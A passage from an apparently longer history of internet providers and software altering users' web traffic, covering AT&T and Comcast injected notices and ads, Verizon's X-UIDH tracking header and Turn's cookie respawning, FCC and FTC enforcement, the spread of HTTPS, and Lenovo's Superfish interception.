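AT&T explained the trial as part of the industry's effort to balance "the experience and economics of free Wi-Fi". Somebody has to pay for a free hotspot, and Mayer called the incentive understandable. Many travellers might accept a few advertisements in return for a connection, a trade MetroFi had offered years earlier.

However, AT&T had not offered users Wi-Fi in exchange for seeing inserted advertisements, which its terms of service did not mention. The closest passage allowed "certain technologies intended to improve your experience", and Mayer doubted that this covered them. The advertisements also had no label linking them to the hotspot, so a visitor to Stanford's page would reasonably have assumed that Stanford had sold the space. AT&T called the trial limited, but it still left users uninformed, as BT's trial had.

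The defence that the service was free was weaker for Comcast. Jeff Kagan, another analyst, told TechNewsWorld that if the service was free, people could decide whether to use it. A reader replied that only people with a Comcast account could use it. Dampier (2014), in *Comcast Inserting Unwanted Ads On Its Customer-Hosted Wi-Fi Network*, wrote that customers hosted most of the hotspots in their own homes and paid more than $8 a month in equipment rental and electricity to do so.

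Even a fair deal between AT&T and the traveller would have left out the websites. The Wall Street Journal gained nothing from AT&T's free Wi-Fi, yet AT&T used the newspaper's page to sell advertising that competed with the newspaper's own. A hotspot can show the same advertisements on its sign-in page without altering anyone else's work, but people see that page only once.

### Comcast's published rules for messages inside web pages

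Comcast had already set out a better case for adding a message to someone else's page. If a customer's computer is infected with malware, the internet provider can see signs of it in the computer's traffic, but the customer may not know and may not read the provider's emails. A warning in the browser would reach the customer quickly and benefit them more than the provider.

*Comcast's Web Notification System Design* (Chung, Kasyanov and colleagues, 2011) described a system for this purpose that Comcast had already deployed. The paper is RFC 6108, part of a series in which internet engineers publish standards and other technical papers. It is not a standard, and the series editor took no position on its value. Four of its five authors worked for Comcast.

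The system handled only the web traffic of customers who were due a warning. The network sent their unencrypted requests to a proxy, which fetched each page and passed it to a second server. If a warning was waiting for the customer, the second server inserted a script that displayed it in a box on top of the page. Once the customer clicked to acknowledge it, the warnings stopped and the traffic returned to its normal route.

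The design requirements limited the system to critical notices and prohibited it from inserting or replacing advertising "under ANY circumstances". It could not store the pages it handled. Engineers had to be able to exempt any website that the script broke. A notice could not ask for a password, and Comcast had to keep a record of each one so that a customer could call to verify it.

The authors expected some readers to object to any change to a web page, however small or well meant. They replied that many companies already sold equipment that changed pages, usually by inspecting all traffic, and that Comcast's design avoided such inspection. They also argued that if documents like theirs went unpublished, internet providers might disclose less about their methods. The main alternative they considered was to block an infected customer's access to everything except a help page, which could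 interrupt a phone call or a game without showing the customer why.

These are good arguments for a malware warning. The customer has a strong interest in the message, the change is visible, the method is public, and the customer can dismiss the warning with a click. The website's owner still hasn't agreed to the change, but a box that briefly covers the page probably does the owner little harm.

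### From malware warnings to modem upgrades

Comcast did not limit its pop-ups to malware warnings. *Comcast Can Interrupt Your Web Browsing With Warnings About Potentially Illegal File-Sharing* (Consumerist, 2015) reported that in November 2015 a developer posted a screenshot of a pop-up accusing the customer of possible copyright infringement. A year later, Comcast was using pop-ups to tell customers that they were close to their monthly data limit. In one such notice, it told a customer who had reached the limit to "sign up for the Unlimited Data option". That is hard to distinguish from an advertisement, which the 2011 rules had banned.

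In December 2017, a customer complained on Comcast's support forum about more than 400 lines of injected code that urged him to replace his modem (bham3dman, 2017, *Comcast is injecting 400+ lines of JavaScript into web pages*). Jason Livingood, a Comcast vice president and co-author of RFC 6108 (2011), replied in the thread. He confirmed that the code came from the system described in that document but denied that Comcast was trying to sell anything. He wrote that the notices went to people whose modems were obsolete or too slow for a coming upgrade, typically after they had ignored several emails. The customer said technical support had found nothing wrong with his modem.

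The 2011 document had anticipated new kinds of notice, but only critical ones, and an outdated modem is not an emergency. Comcast wrote the rules for its own system and alone decided what counted as critical. According to Techdirt's *Comcast Takes Heat For Injecting Messages Into Internet Traffic*, the company's engineers pointed to the document each time somebody rediscovered the pop-ups. The document disclosed the technique, but few customers would have read it.

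The software developer Chris Dzombak objected even to notices that customers might find useful. In *Why Comcast injecting messages into web traffic is dangerous* (2016), he argued that the notices taught people to expect important messages from Comcast on unrelated websites. Any website, or any advertisement on one, could show a box with Comcast's logo and ask for a password. Comcast's promise never to ask for one would not help, because customers didn't know about it and criminals would ignore it. Livingood replied on Twitter that Dzombak's points were fair, according to The Register's *Comcast is the honey badger of ISPs* (2016).

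The 2011 document did give customers one way to check a notice, by calling customer support. The customer with the modem notice tried this in 2017. He spoke to seven supervisors, and each had either never heard of the system or did not know how to turn it off. Livingood called this a failure on Comcast's side and said the notice should have appeared in the customer's account.

Another customer documented more accidental harm in *Xfinity is Man-in-the-Middle (MITM) Attacking my Internet* (Piechowski, 2019). He counted 581 lines of injected code in a notice that he had used 90% of his data allowance. The code added 48.5 kilobytes to his usage, delayed the page by about a quarter of a second, and disrupted keyboard navigation, which many disabled people depend on. It also broke a download from an older software repository, because the program fetching the files required a precise format and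 could not handle a message written for a person. An intermediary that adds a friendly sentence to an AI answer can cause the same failure if software processes the answer.

Comcast eventually withdrew the system. In March 2021, *Document Action* (Farrel, 2021) announced that RFC 6108 was now classed as historic because Comcast no longer used the system it described. The notice did not explain the withdrawal, but the system worked only on unencrypted pages, and few of those remained by then.

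### Who noticed, and what went unseen

Singel, Mayer, Dzombak and Piechowski all saw something out of place on a screen and could read a page's code or find out where it came from. People without those skills could easily blame the wrong party. Some visitors to the 2007 test page angrily accused their internet provider of changes that their own firewall had made. Comcast's hotspot programme ran for months before Singel's discovery made the news, even though its banner reappeared every seven minutes.

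None of the websites whose pages were changed made these discoveries, so the known cases are probably the ones conspicuous enough for readers to notice. *Here Be Web Proxies*, a later measurement study, notes that users may never learn of a proxy unless it malfunctions badly or changes content noticeably. An intermediary trying to stay hidden can avoid both, as BT's engineers did when they stopped using scripts after the first trial.

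Finding less obvious changes takes a large number of connections. Chung, Choffnes and Mislove, in *Tunneling for Transparency*, explain that most successful studies needed special hardware, software that volunteers installed, or access to a popular website. Reis and colleagues got enough visitors from a day on the front page of Slashdot and Digg. *Website-Targeted False Content Injection by Network Operators* (2016) describes another group that bought advertising through several networks. Its specially made advertisement checked for altered pages in viewers' browsers.

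## Verizon's tracking header and the limits of the FCC's power

In December 2012 Verizon Wireless, one of the largest US mobile carriers, began adding a tracking code to its customers' web requests. Because Verizon changed only the outgoing request, customers saw no sign of the code on the pages they loaded, whereas AT&T's hotspot advertisements had been visible there. Verizon did not disclose the practice until October 2014.

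### A code in every unencrypted request

When a customer's phone requested an unencrypted page, Verizon's network added a header called X-UIDH (for "unique identifier header") to the request. The header contained a string of about 50 characters, according to WIRED's *Verizon's 'Perma-Cookie' Is a Privacy-Killing Machine* (2014). The string went to the website and to any advertising company whose material the page loaded over HTTP. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, later wrote in *In the Matter of Turn Inc* that Verizon did this to more than 100 million people, who could not prevent it.

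Verizon used the code in two advertising programmes, which the law firm Cooley describes in *FCC settlement with Verizon over use of supercookies hints at new rules* (2016). Verizon Selects, which customers had to opt in to, built profiles from the websites they visited, their location and the apps they used. Relevant Mobile Advertising, which enrolled customers unless they opted out, used less detailed information, such as email addresses and interests that Verizon obtained from other companies. An advertising company in the programme could use the code to look up what Verizon knew about a customer.

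Verizon added the header after a request had left the phone, so deleting cookies, using private browsing mode and changing the browser's privacy settings had no effect on it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) pointed out in 2014 that the header also revealed more than a cookie. Each cookie goes to one site, but the header carried the same code to every unencrypted site and to the servers behind many apps.

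Verizon changed each customer's code from time to time, but an advertising network could link the old code to the new one. Suppose the network has stored cookie A in a customer's browser and has received it with code X. Verizon then replaces X with Y. The next request carries cookie A and code Y, so the network learns that X and Y belong to the same person. If the customer deletes cookie A, the next request still carries Y, and the network can look up Y and find A. To avoid being recognized, the customer would have to delete the cookie just as Verizon changed the code, and Verizon did not say how often it changed the codes.

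Customers could not detect the header with a phone alone. They needed a web server that recorded every header it received, and few people run one. Website owners' servers received the header, but most servers do not log unfamiliar headers. Once the practice became known, EFF pointed readers to test pages that showed whether their carrier was adding a code.

The header also reached people who had no contract with Verizon. EFF found it on the connections of Straight Talk, which resold access to Verizon's network. Verizon excluded corporate and government customers from its marketing, and EFF reasoned that if their traffic really had no header, Verizon could leave it out for everyone else. FCC investigators later found that Verizon had tagged corporate and government lines too, although they were not eligible for the advertising programmes.

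Verizon could not insert the header into HTTPS requests. EFF worried that this would discourage encryption, because a website that wanted its tracking code could get it by staying on HTTP. An AT&T patent for a similar header recommended redirecting secure requests to unencrypted addresses.

### How Turn restored deleted cookies

After the disclosure, Verizon told customers that websites and advertising companies were unlikely to use the header to build profiles. Jonathan Mayer, who later exposed AT&T's hotspot advertisements, looked for a company that was doing so and reported his results in *The Turn-Verizon Zombie Cookie* (Web Policy, 2015).

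Mayer wrote a program that visited popular websites and cleared its cookies after every page. He ran it once with a Verizon header attached to each request and once without, and looked for cookie values that reappeared only in the run with the header. One value, set by the advertising company Turn, returned on more than a hundred pages. Turn, one of Verizon's marketing partners, ran auctions in which advertisers bid to show an ad to a particular visitor.

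Mayer then sent requests to Turn's server by hand. Without a Verizon header, each request produced a new identifying number. With the header, the server's reply set a new number and then overwrote it with the old one. The same thing happened when he replaced the header's value with "totallybogus", so Turn was evidently using whatever value it received to identify the person. Mayer also saw the restored number pass between Turn and more than thirty other businesses, including Google and Facebook, though he could not tell what they did with it.

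Neither Verizon's opt-out nor Turn's stopped the tracking. Mayer's test accounts had both Verizon programmes switched off, but that only stopped Verizon from supplying further information about the customer, and the header remained. Turn recorded a customer's opt-out in a cookie. When Mayer opted out and later cleared his cookies, the tracking cookie came back without the opt-out cookie.

Turn at first defended its method. "We are trying to use the most persistent identifier that we can," its chief privacy officer, Max Ochoa, told ProPublica for *Zombie Cookie*. The company did not regard clearing cookies as a request to stop tracking, which is somewhat reasonable, since people clear cookies for many reasons, such as to fix a faulty page. But Turn's privacy policy told people they could block its cookies in the browser and did not mention the header. Turn also said the header helped it remember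 who had opted out. ProPublica tested this and found that the industry's opt-out system did not list the Verizon users as opted out, even after Turn claimed to have fixed the fault.

Turn stopped using the header within days of Mayer's report. In December 2016 it settled FTC charges that it had misled people about whether blocking cookies would limit its tracking and whether its opt-out worked in mobile apps. The twenty-year settlement required Turn to provide a working opt-out and describe its tracking methods accurately, according to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment*. Turn paid nothing. MediaPost's *FTC Finalizes Privacy Settlement With Turn* explained that the FTC cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice but can seek penalties if the company breaks the resulting order.

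The FTC did not charge Verizon. Jamie Hine, an FTC staff lawyer, saw "no ill intent" in Verizon's programme and thought the header arguably had a legitimate use, according to IAPP's *Advertising Company Takes a Turn Under FTC's Wagging Finger*. Hine thought Turn went wrong by exploiting a code that it knew was harder to escape than a cookie. Hine's view seems generous to Verizon, because researchers had publicly warned of this use months before Mayer found it. Ochoa also told ProPublica that Turn had discussed its use of the header with Verizon, and that Verizon was "quite satisfied". Verizon said only that it would review the matter.

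### The consent decree of March 2016

The FCC opened an investigation of Verizon in December 2014, after press reports and customers' complaints. The next month, senators on the Commerce Committee wrote to the company about Turn. One day later, Verizon said it would let customers remove the header altogether, as EFF's *Under Senate Pressure, Verizon Improves Its Supercookie Opt-Out* (2015) reported. This opt-out became available in late March 2015, when Verizon also began disclosing the header in its privacy policy. Later that year, the company said it would send the header only to businesses it owned, which by then included the internet company AOL.

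The investigation ended on March 7, 2016, with a consent decree, a negotiated settlement that the FCC can enforce. The FCC's *Daily Digest* (2016) lists it as DA 16-242. Verizon paid $1.35 million and accepted a three-year compliance plan. Arnold & Porter's *FCC Fines Verizon Wireless US$1.35 Million for Use of Tracking Cookies* (2016) sets out the main duties:

- Verizon needed a customer's opt-in consent before it shared the header with another company for targeted advertising, and the customer could withdraw that consent later.
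- To share the header among its own companies, Verizon could use either opt-in or opt-out consent.
- It had to generate the codes by reasonable and accepted security methods.
- It had to keep removing the header from business, government and resellers' lines within a reasonable time after activation.

Verizon also had to appoint a compliance officer and report regularly to the FCC. For its own advertising, it could keep inserting the header into the traffic of anyone who had not opted out.

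The decree allowed this because the FCC had relied on two rules that cover customer information, not the integrity of customers' traffic. The Open Internet Transparency Rule of 2010 requires internet providers to publish accurate information about how they manage their networks and the terms on which they sell access. Verizon had not disclosed the header for nearly two years. Section 222 of the Communications Act requires carriers to protect customers' "proprietary information", such as details of the services they buy. Kelley Drye's *Verizon Agrees to Pay $1.35 Million to Settle FCC "Supercookie" Investigation* reads the decree as suggesting that Turn's misuse of the header showed that Verizon had failed to protect this information.

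The FCC's argument under Section 222 was weak. Cooley noted that the FCC extended its customer-data rules to internet access only in 2015, after most of the conduct it was investigating, so the agency may have relied on information from Verizon's telephone business. The FCC did not explain this in the decree. It also did not treat adding a code to a user's request as an offence in itself. If Verizon had described the header accurately in 2012 and offered a working opt-out, the FCC would probably have had little to pursue.

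### A fine of about a cent per customer

The $1.35 million fine came to little more than one cent for each of the 100 million people in the FTC's complaint. Verizon Wireless had revenue of roughly $90 billion a year at the time, so it took in the amount of the fine about every eight minutes. Comparing the fine with income from the two advertising programmes would be fairer, but Verizon did not publish that figure.

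Kelley Drye judged that Verizon had escaped "relatively unscathed" compared with other companies. In 2014 Verizon had paid $7.4 million to settle a case about its failure to send customers opt-out notices before using their data in marketing (Covington, *FCC Adopts Consent Decree Regarding Verizon CPNI Opt-Out Notices*, 2014). A year later it agreed to a $90 million settlement, including refunds, over third-party charges its customers had never authorised (FCC, *In the Matter of Cellco Partnership d/b/a Verizon Wireless*, 2015). A tracking header adds no charge to a customer's bill, so the harm is harder to value in money, which probably helps to explain the smaller penalty.

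In the Associated Press' *Verizon to pay $1.4M in 'supercookie' FCC settlement* (2016), EFF lawyer Nate Cardozo said he expected the decree to make other companies "think twice" before tracking customers without explicit consent. Law firms took notice. Data Protection Report's *Verizon settles FCC privacy investigation over use of supercookies* (2016) advised companies to consider whether any law "conceivably could" prohibit the tracking they had in mind, and Kelley Drye told carriers to review their suppliers' practices as well as their own.

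Most of the changes in behaviour came before the fine. AT&T, which had been inserting a similar code, stopped in November 2014, a month before the FCC's investigation began. Turn gave up the header in January 2015, and Verizon promised a real opt-out within a day of the senators' letter. Publicity and political pressure seem to have done more than the penalty. By the time of the decree, Verizon said it was not sending the header to outside advertisers, so the opt-in requirement restricted a business it had already left. The requirement would still have made it hard to return to that business, because few customers would have opted in. The decree gave carriers much more reason to disclose such a header than to avoid inserting one.

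### Comcast's forged messages

The FCC had acted against a carrier for altering traffic once before, and had lost in court. The case concerned BitTorrent, a system in which users' computers exchange pieces of a file directly with one another. When one computer detects a serious fault, it can send a "reset" message that tells the other to close the connection. Comcast's equipment injected traffic in the strict sense by sending each computer a reset that appeared to come from the other, which made both close the connection.

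The FCC's *Formal Complaint of Free Press and Public Knowledge Against Comcast Corporation* (2008) records that Comcast changed its account of this several times. In August 2007 a spokesman denied that the company blocked or slowed any application. After the Associated Press ran tests across the country and published the results in October, Comcast admitted to interfering, but only when the network was congested. Robert Topolski, who later examined NebuAd, was then a Comcast customer and found that resets ended about 40% of his BitTorrent uploads whatever the time of day. In July 2008 Comcast conceded that it sent the resets regardless of congestion.

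The FCC voted three to two against Comcast on August 1, 2008. The majority noted that BitTorrent users could watch video that competed with Comcast's own pay-per-view service, which gave the company a motive beyond easing congestion. The FCC ordered Comcast to disclose its methods within 30 days and to stop by the end of the year. The *Statement of Chairman Kevin J. Martin* opens by comparing the company to a post office that opens letters, decides not to deliver them and returns them marked "address unknown". The FCC did not fine Comcast, which said it had already set the year-end deadline for itself.

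One of the dissenters, Robert McDowell, called the evidence "thin and conflicting" and objected that the FCC had not confirmed the charges independently, according to Multichannel News' *FCC Hammers Comcast*. His objection to the procedure was fair, since the agency relied on tests by journalists, EFF and customers. But by then Comcast itself had confirmed the main charge.

A federal appeals court overturned the order in April 2010, in *Comcast Corporation v. FCC*, without endorsing forged resets. It held that Congress had given the FCC no express power over how an internet provider manages its network, and that the agency had failed to connect its order to any specific duty Congress had assigned it.

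### Fifteen years of changing rules

Most of the later disputes depended on how US law classifies internet access. The FCC can closely regulate providers of telecommunications services, such as telephone calls, as common carriers, which must serve everyone on fair terms. It has little power over information services, and in 2010 it classed internet access as one.

That December the FCC adopted formal rules against blocking and unreasonable discrimination, along with the Transparency Rule, which required disclosure. Verizon sued, and in 2014 the appeals court struck down the first two rules because they treated internet providers like common carriers. Only the Transparency Rule survived. Verizon had helped remove the stronger rules before the FCC began to investigate its header.

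In 2015 the FCC reclassified internet access as a telecommunications service. Its rules banned blocking traffic, slowing it down and charging for priority. They did not mention inserting material into traffic, though a general standard against unreasonable interference with users and websites might have covered it. Reclassification also brought internet access under Section 222, and in October 2016 the FCC used that section to adopt privacy rules for internet providers. The privacy rules would have required opt-in consent before a provider used or shared a customer's browsing history for advertising.

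Under a clause in Verizon's decree, the privacy rules would also have replaced the decree's matching terms. But Congress repealed the rules in the spring of 2017, before the consent requirements took effect. The repeal law forbids the FCC from adopting substantially the same rules again unless Congress passes a new law allowing them. Verizon's compliance plan expired in 2019, and nothing similar replaced it.

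In December 2017, under a new chairman, the FCC reclassified internet access as an information service and dropped the 2015 bans, but it kept a disclosure rule. It reversed itself again in April 2024. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended the 2024 rules before they took effect and set them aside on January 2, 2025. Because the Supreme Court had ruled six months earlier that judges need not defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, the Sixth Circuit interpreted the statute itself and concluded that internet access is an information service. A new FCC majority could change the classification before the Sixth Circuit's ruling, but doing so now would probably take Congress or the Supreme Court.

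### What still applies in 2026

The Transparency Rule of 2017 is still in effect. An internet provider that altered traffic and concealed or misrepresented the practice would risk a case like the one Verizon settled. The FCC has recently shown little interest in stricter disclosure. In 2026 it loosened a related rule on the price labels providers must show customers, according to Consumers' Checkbook's *FCC Weakens Price Transparency Rule for Broadband Providers*.

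Section 222 still protects telephone customers' data, and fines under it can survive a challenge. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the FCC in a dispute over its fines on AT&T and Verizon for selling access to customers' locations, according to *brendan carr*, a collection of posts on the news site Techdirt (Bode, 2026). The ruling doesn't extend Section 222 to internet access, so it would have limited use against another tracking header.

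The FTC can act against internet providers for deceptive or unfair practices. Its founding law exempts common carriers, so it could not act over internet access while the 2015 classification was in force, but the exemption does not cover information services. The FTC's case against Turn suggests it would look for a false statement about tracking. Proving that a fully disclosed alteration was unfair would be harder.

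Some states go further. California's 2018 net neutrality law forbids internet providers from blocking or degrading lawful traffic. Forged resets would almost certainly violate it, but a tracking header may not, because the page still arrives intact and on time. Maine's 2019 privacy law fits Verizon's conduct more closely. It requires internet providers to get a customer's express consent before using or sharing personal information, including browsing history and device identifiers.

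These state laws survive partly because the FCC gave up its authority. An appeals court ruled in 2019 that the agency could not disclaim the power to regulate internet access and then forbid all states from regulating it. A cable association was still contesting this limit in September 2026, when it argued that the FCC could stop states from regulating the price of internet access, according to Law360's *Cable Biz Insists FCC Can Preempt Broadband Rate Regs*.

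No federal rule specifically forbids a carrier from inserting a code into unencrypted requests if the carrier describes the practice accurately. Customers in Maine have more protection than those in most other states.

### Whether carriers need rules of their own

Verizon argued after the settlement that its header was one advertising identifier among many. It said that Google and Apple also assign identifiers to phones, and that users have to reset those by hand, whereas Verizon changed its code automatically. It wanted privacy rules for carriers to match those for other internet companies. Opponents of the FCC's 2016 privacy rules similarly argued that the rules would have held only carriers to a stricter standard, even though Google and Facebook also learn a great deal about what people read.

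The two kinds of identifier worked differently, although equal treatment is a reasonable aim. The FTC's complaint against Turn noted that Apple and Google contractually barred app developers from linking an old identifier to its replacement, so a user who reset the identifier could separate future tracking from past tracking. Apple's identifier was also unavailable to websites in the browser. Verizon sent its identifier to every server that received an unencrypted request, including those of companies with which it had no contract. It could not enforce conditions on recipients it didn't know about, and it failed to restrain even Turn, a partner.

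A better argument for light regulation is that broad rules can restrict useful practices. Carriers have to manage congestion and block attacks, and a regulator that condemns a technique on incomplete evidence may discourage legitimate uses of it. Public pressure can also work faster than a regulator. Turn abandoned the header within days, while the FCC took fifteen months to reach its settlement.

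But this kind of pressure starts only after somebody finds the alteration, which took almost two years in Verizon's case. Customers who found out could not easily avoid the header by changing how they browsed, and many were under contract or had few other carriers to choose from. A narrow rule requiring carriers to get opt-in consent before altering traffic for advertising would have made it clear to Verizon from the start that it needed consent, without restricting congestion management. The disclosure rule had not made this clear, although it had been in force since November 2011, more than a year before Verizon inserted its first header.

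## How HTTPS stopped injection in the network, and how Superfish got round it

Verizon could add its tracking header only to unencrypted requests, and Comcast's pop-ups appeared only on unencrypted pages. In 2015, while the FCC was still investigating Verizon, browsers loaded fewer than half of all pages over HTTPS. About five years later, they loaded nearly all pages over HTTPS, so internet providers could alter little traffic, whatever the law allowed.

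Software on the reader's own computer could still change those pages. In 2014 Lenovo began selling laptops with a preinstalled program that inserted advertisements into encrypted sites.

### Why an altered page doesn't reach the reader

If an internet provider tries to add an advertisement to a newspaper's page while a customer is loading it over HTTPS, the change fails the browser's check and the browser closes the connection. The customer gets an error or an incomplete page, without the provider's advertisement.

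To insert readable text, the provider would have to pose as the newspaper and become an end point itself. Without the newspaper's private key, it would need a new certificate in the newspaper's name, and the browser would check who had signed it. Certificate authorities are organisations that sign a website's certificate after confirming that the applicant controls the website's name. Every device or browser keeps a list of *root certificates* that it trusts to verify the identity of any website. If the newspaper's supposed certificate doesn't lead back to one of these, the browser warns the customer that the connection is untrusted.

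The provider could also try to persuade a listed authority to sign a false certificate. An authority that agreed would risk its business, because browser makers can stop trusting it. HTTPS therefore depends on the list of trusted authorities, and anyone who can add a root certificate to a device's list can pose as any website to the browsers that use it.

HTTPS blocks both helpful and harmful changes in the network. Reis and colleagues thought this made it too rigid. They also considered it too expensive, and offered their tripwire as a cheaper check.

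### Slow pages and paid certificates

In 2008, HTTPS slowed page loading and reduced server capacity. Reis and colleagues loaded a copy of a large bank's home page over a simulated broadband line. The first script ran after about 240 milliseconds over HTTP and 840 over HTTPS, because the browser and server first had to complete a handshake of several messages. The computing work of these handshakes also accounted for most of the server's lost capacity. The real bank served its home page, including the login form, over HTTP and encrypted only the password that the customer sent back.

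Website owners also had to obtain a certificate. Let's Encrypt (2025) recalled in a conference talk that before 2015 this was mostly a complicated manual process and often expensive. Many owners doubted that they needed HTTPS.

Let's Encrypt is a non-profit certificate authority that opened to the public in late 2015. Its certificates are free, and software on the web server automatically requests a certificate, proves that it controls the site's name, installs the certificate and later renews it. By its own count, Let's Encrypt (2025) issued its millionth certificate in March 2016, was issuing a million a day by September 2018, and often issued ten million a day in late 2025. In *A Note from our Executive Director*, Aas (2025) wrote that 39% of page loads were encrypted when the project started, and that by 2025 over 95% were in many parts of the world. He added that Let's Encrypt could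 not claim all the credit.

Google's figures for its Chrome browser show a similar rise. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) puts the share of page loads over HTTPS at 30–45% in 2015 and 95–99% around 2020, after which it levelled off. Much of the remainder is pages on private networks, such as a home router's settings page, for which a trusted certificate is hard to get. Excluding those pages raises the share on Linux from 84% to nearly 97%. Firefox's figure is lower, about 80% in 2025 according to the software developer Willison (2025), so Chrome's numbers may overstate adoption across the web as a whole.

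### Browser makers as enforcers

In 2018 Chrome began to label every HTTP page "Not secure". Until then, unencrypted websites had looked normal to visitors. After the change, their owners had to explain the label or get a certificate, which was by then free.

*Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) describes three weaknesses in the label. People overlook it, it appears only after the browser has made the insecure connection, and it never appears for an HTTP address that immediately redirects to an HTTPS one. Many sites keep such HTTP addresses for visitors who follow old links. A hotspot operator could answer the first, unencrypted request to one of these addresses with its own page.

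Chrome now tries HTTPS first and asks for the user's permission before it opens a public site over HTTP. Google introduced this as an optional setting in 2022 and turned it on for all users in October 2026. If a network tried to force the browser back to HTTP by blocking the HTTPS connection, Chrome would ask the user before loading the site.

Chrome shows its permission prompt for an insecure site once, and again only if the user hasn't visited the site for at least two weeks (Pogorelec, 2026, *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt*). It exempts local addresses such as a router's. In a given week, nearly 95% of desktop users don't see the prompt. In 2015, when more than half of page loads were unencrypted, people would have seen it far more often and might have learned to click through it.

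Google decides what Chrome will accept, though it has no legal authority over websites or certificate authorities. On December 3, 2026, Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that from March 15, 2027, Chrome would no longer trust one type of certificate authority key, ECDSA P-256. Websites that depend on such a key have a little over three months from the announcement to replace their certificates before visitors see a full-page warning.

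Google can set such deadlines because it controls a very widely used browser. It also earns most of its income from advertising, and injected advertisements compete with the ones it sells. Protecting its users' security therefore also served its commercial interest, which may not be the case in every dispute over altered content.

### How much ad injection drove the change

NebuAd and Phorm were in the news in 2008, but most page loads were still unencrypted in 2015. This delay suggests that anger at injected advertising was not enough to move websites to HTTPS.

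Surveillance gave engineers a stronger motive to encrypt traffic. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how much internet traffic intelligence agencies were collecting. *Effects of Pervasive Encryption on Operators* (Moriarty and Morton, 2018) links the growth of encryption directly to these revelations. Google and Yahoo encrypted the traffic between their own data centres. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, declared mass monitoring an attack, and in November 2014 its sister body, the Internet Architecture Board, called for wider encryption. Moriarty and Morton also note that attacks which alter traffic had been a reason for encryption long before the revelations.

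Google's recent explanations focus more on crime. Thompson and colleagues justify the permission prompt by describing attackers who hijack an unencrypted visit to deliver malware, and they don't mention internet providers' ads.

Some advocates did use injection as an argument for HTTPS. The commentary *10 Years of Let's Encrypt Certificates* lists Comcast's pop-ups, Verizon's header and advertisements on hotel and airport Wi-Fi among the reasons HTTPS matters. The French network engineer Bortzmeyer (2018), in *RFC 8404*, cited the internet provider Orange Tunisie as a current example of a company that modified its customers' data. Such cases probably helped persuade website owners who thought they had nothing secret to protect, since injection could damage even a public page. But surveillance, free certificates and pressure from browser makers explain the timing of the move to HTTPS much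 better. Ad injection on networks seems to have ended mainly as a side effect of measures against other threats.

### What internet providers lost

Internet providers also read traffic for useful purposes. A carrier could store a popular video near its customers to avoid fetching it again for each of them, shrink images for people on slow connections, block harmful sites, or find out why a page would not load. Moriarty, of the computer company Dell EMC, and Morton, of AT&T's research laboratory, described these functions and operators' worries about losing them in RFC 8404. The IETF classes the document as informational and claims no consensus behind it, and Moriarty and Morton state that it does not endorse the practices it describes.

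Storing copies is still possible, but the website now has to arrange it. A newspaper can hire a delivery company such as Cloudflare, which handles the encrypted connection with the reader and returns a stored copy from a nearby server. Cloudflare handled about 5% of web traffic in 2016. Like an old carrier's cache, it can read and alter the page, but the newspaper chose it and can stop using it.

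Compression is a more serious loss. Many websites compress their own pages before encrypting them, but a mobile carrier could shrink the pages of every site, including those whose owners had never thought about readers with slow or expensive connections.

Filtering moved to the devices, where a school or employer can install filtering software on computers it owns. Moriarty and Morton distinguish organisations that own the data on their networks, or have explicit agreements to monitor users, from internet providers that may be reading content without permission. They add that packet sizes and the outer layers of addressing information are usually accurate enough for much routine traffic management.

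Moriarty and Morton also listed header insertion, which Verizon had misused, among the affected practices. Some operators had gone further and prevented mail servers from agreeing on encryption, so that messages stayed readable. Moriarty and Morton wrote that this made it possible to insert a tracking code, and that such actions count as an attack. They hoped that standards engineers and operators would discuss operators' needs earlier and find methods that did not require reading people's traffic. The IETF had already accepted that encryption should not make networks unmanageable, but it did not accept that this entitled operators to the contents of the traffic.

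### Superfish on Lenovo's laptops

Superfish, a California company, sold advertising based on pictures. If someone on a shopping site moved the cursor over an owl pendant, Superfish's software displayed pop-up ads for similar pendants from the company's retail partners. In August 2014 Lenovo began installing a version of the software, called VisualDiscovery, on some laptops it sold in the United States.

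The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Lenovo (United States) Inc*, explains how the program came to intercept encrypted pages. Lenovo wanted the advertisements to appear in every browser, including any that customers installed later, so Superfish licensed a tool from another company, Komodia, to handle traffic outside the browser. Superfish warned Lenovo that antivirus companies might block the tool, but Lenovo approved it without asking for more information.

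On a customer's laptop, it worked as follows:

1. VisualDiscovery added its own root certificate to the list in Windows.
2. When the customer opened an encrypted shopping site, the program stopped the request on the laptop and made its own HTTPS connection to the site.
3. It created a certificate in the site's name, signed it with the root certificate's private key and gave it to the browser. The browser found the root on its list and accepted the connection.
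4. The program decrypted the site's page, added the code for the advertisements, encrypted the page again and passed it to the browser.

VisualDiscovery altered the page on the customer's own machine, after receiving it from the shop over one TLS connection and before sending it to the browser over another. TLS protected the page from alteration on both connections, as it does when an API router ends one connection and opens another.

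VisualDiscovery could read everything the customer exchanged with websites, including passwords and medical information. It sent Superfish less than that, including the address of each page, the text beside product pictures and an identifier for the laptop, but Superfish could have collected more at any time.

Lenovo did not tell customers about the program before they bought the laptop. The program had no desktop icon and did not appear in the Start menu's list of programs. On their first visit to a shopping site, customers saw a pop-up saying that the browser could now find "visually similar products and best prices". Closing the pop-up counted as accepting the program. A small link at the bottom let customers opt out, but this stopped the advertisements and not the interception, the same defect as in NebuAd's opt-out.

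### One private key on every machine

A certificate authority closely guards the private key of its root certificate, because anyone who has the key can sign a certificate for any website. VisualDiscovery needed to sign new certificates while the customer browsed, so its private key had to be on the laptop. Every laptop had the same key, protected by the same password, "komodia", although the software could have generated a different key on each machine. Security researchers cracked the password in less than an hour.

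An attacker therefore needed the key from only one affected laptop. The attacker could set up a Wi-Fi hotspot in a café and use the key to sign a certificate for a false bank site. Any affected Lenovo on that network would show the site as an apparently secure page because it trusted the same root certificate, while an ordinary computer would show a browser warning. Giving each laptop a separate key would have limited the damage from a stolen key to the laptop it came from.

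The program had a second flaw that an attacker could exploit without the key. It did not properly check a website's certificate before replacing it with its own, so an impostor site with an invalid certificate still looked secure. EFF's data from affected laptops showed that their owners had visited sites with invalid certificates and received no warning.

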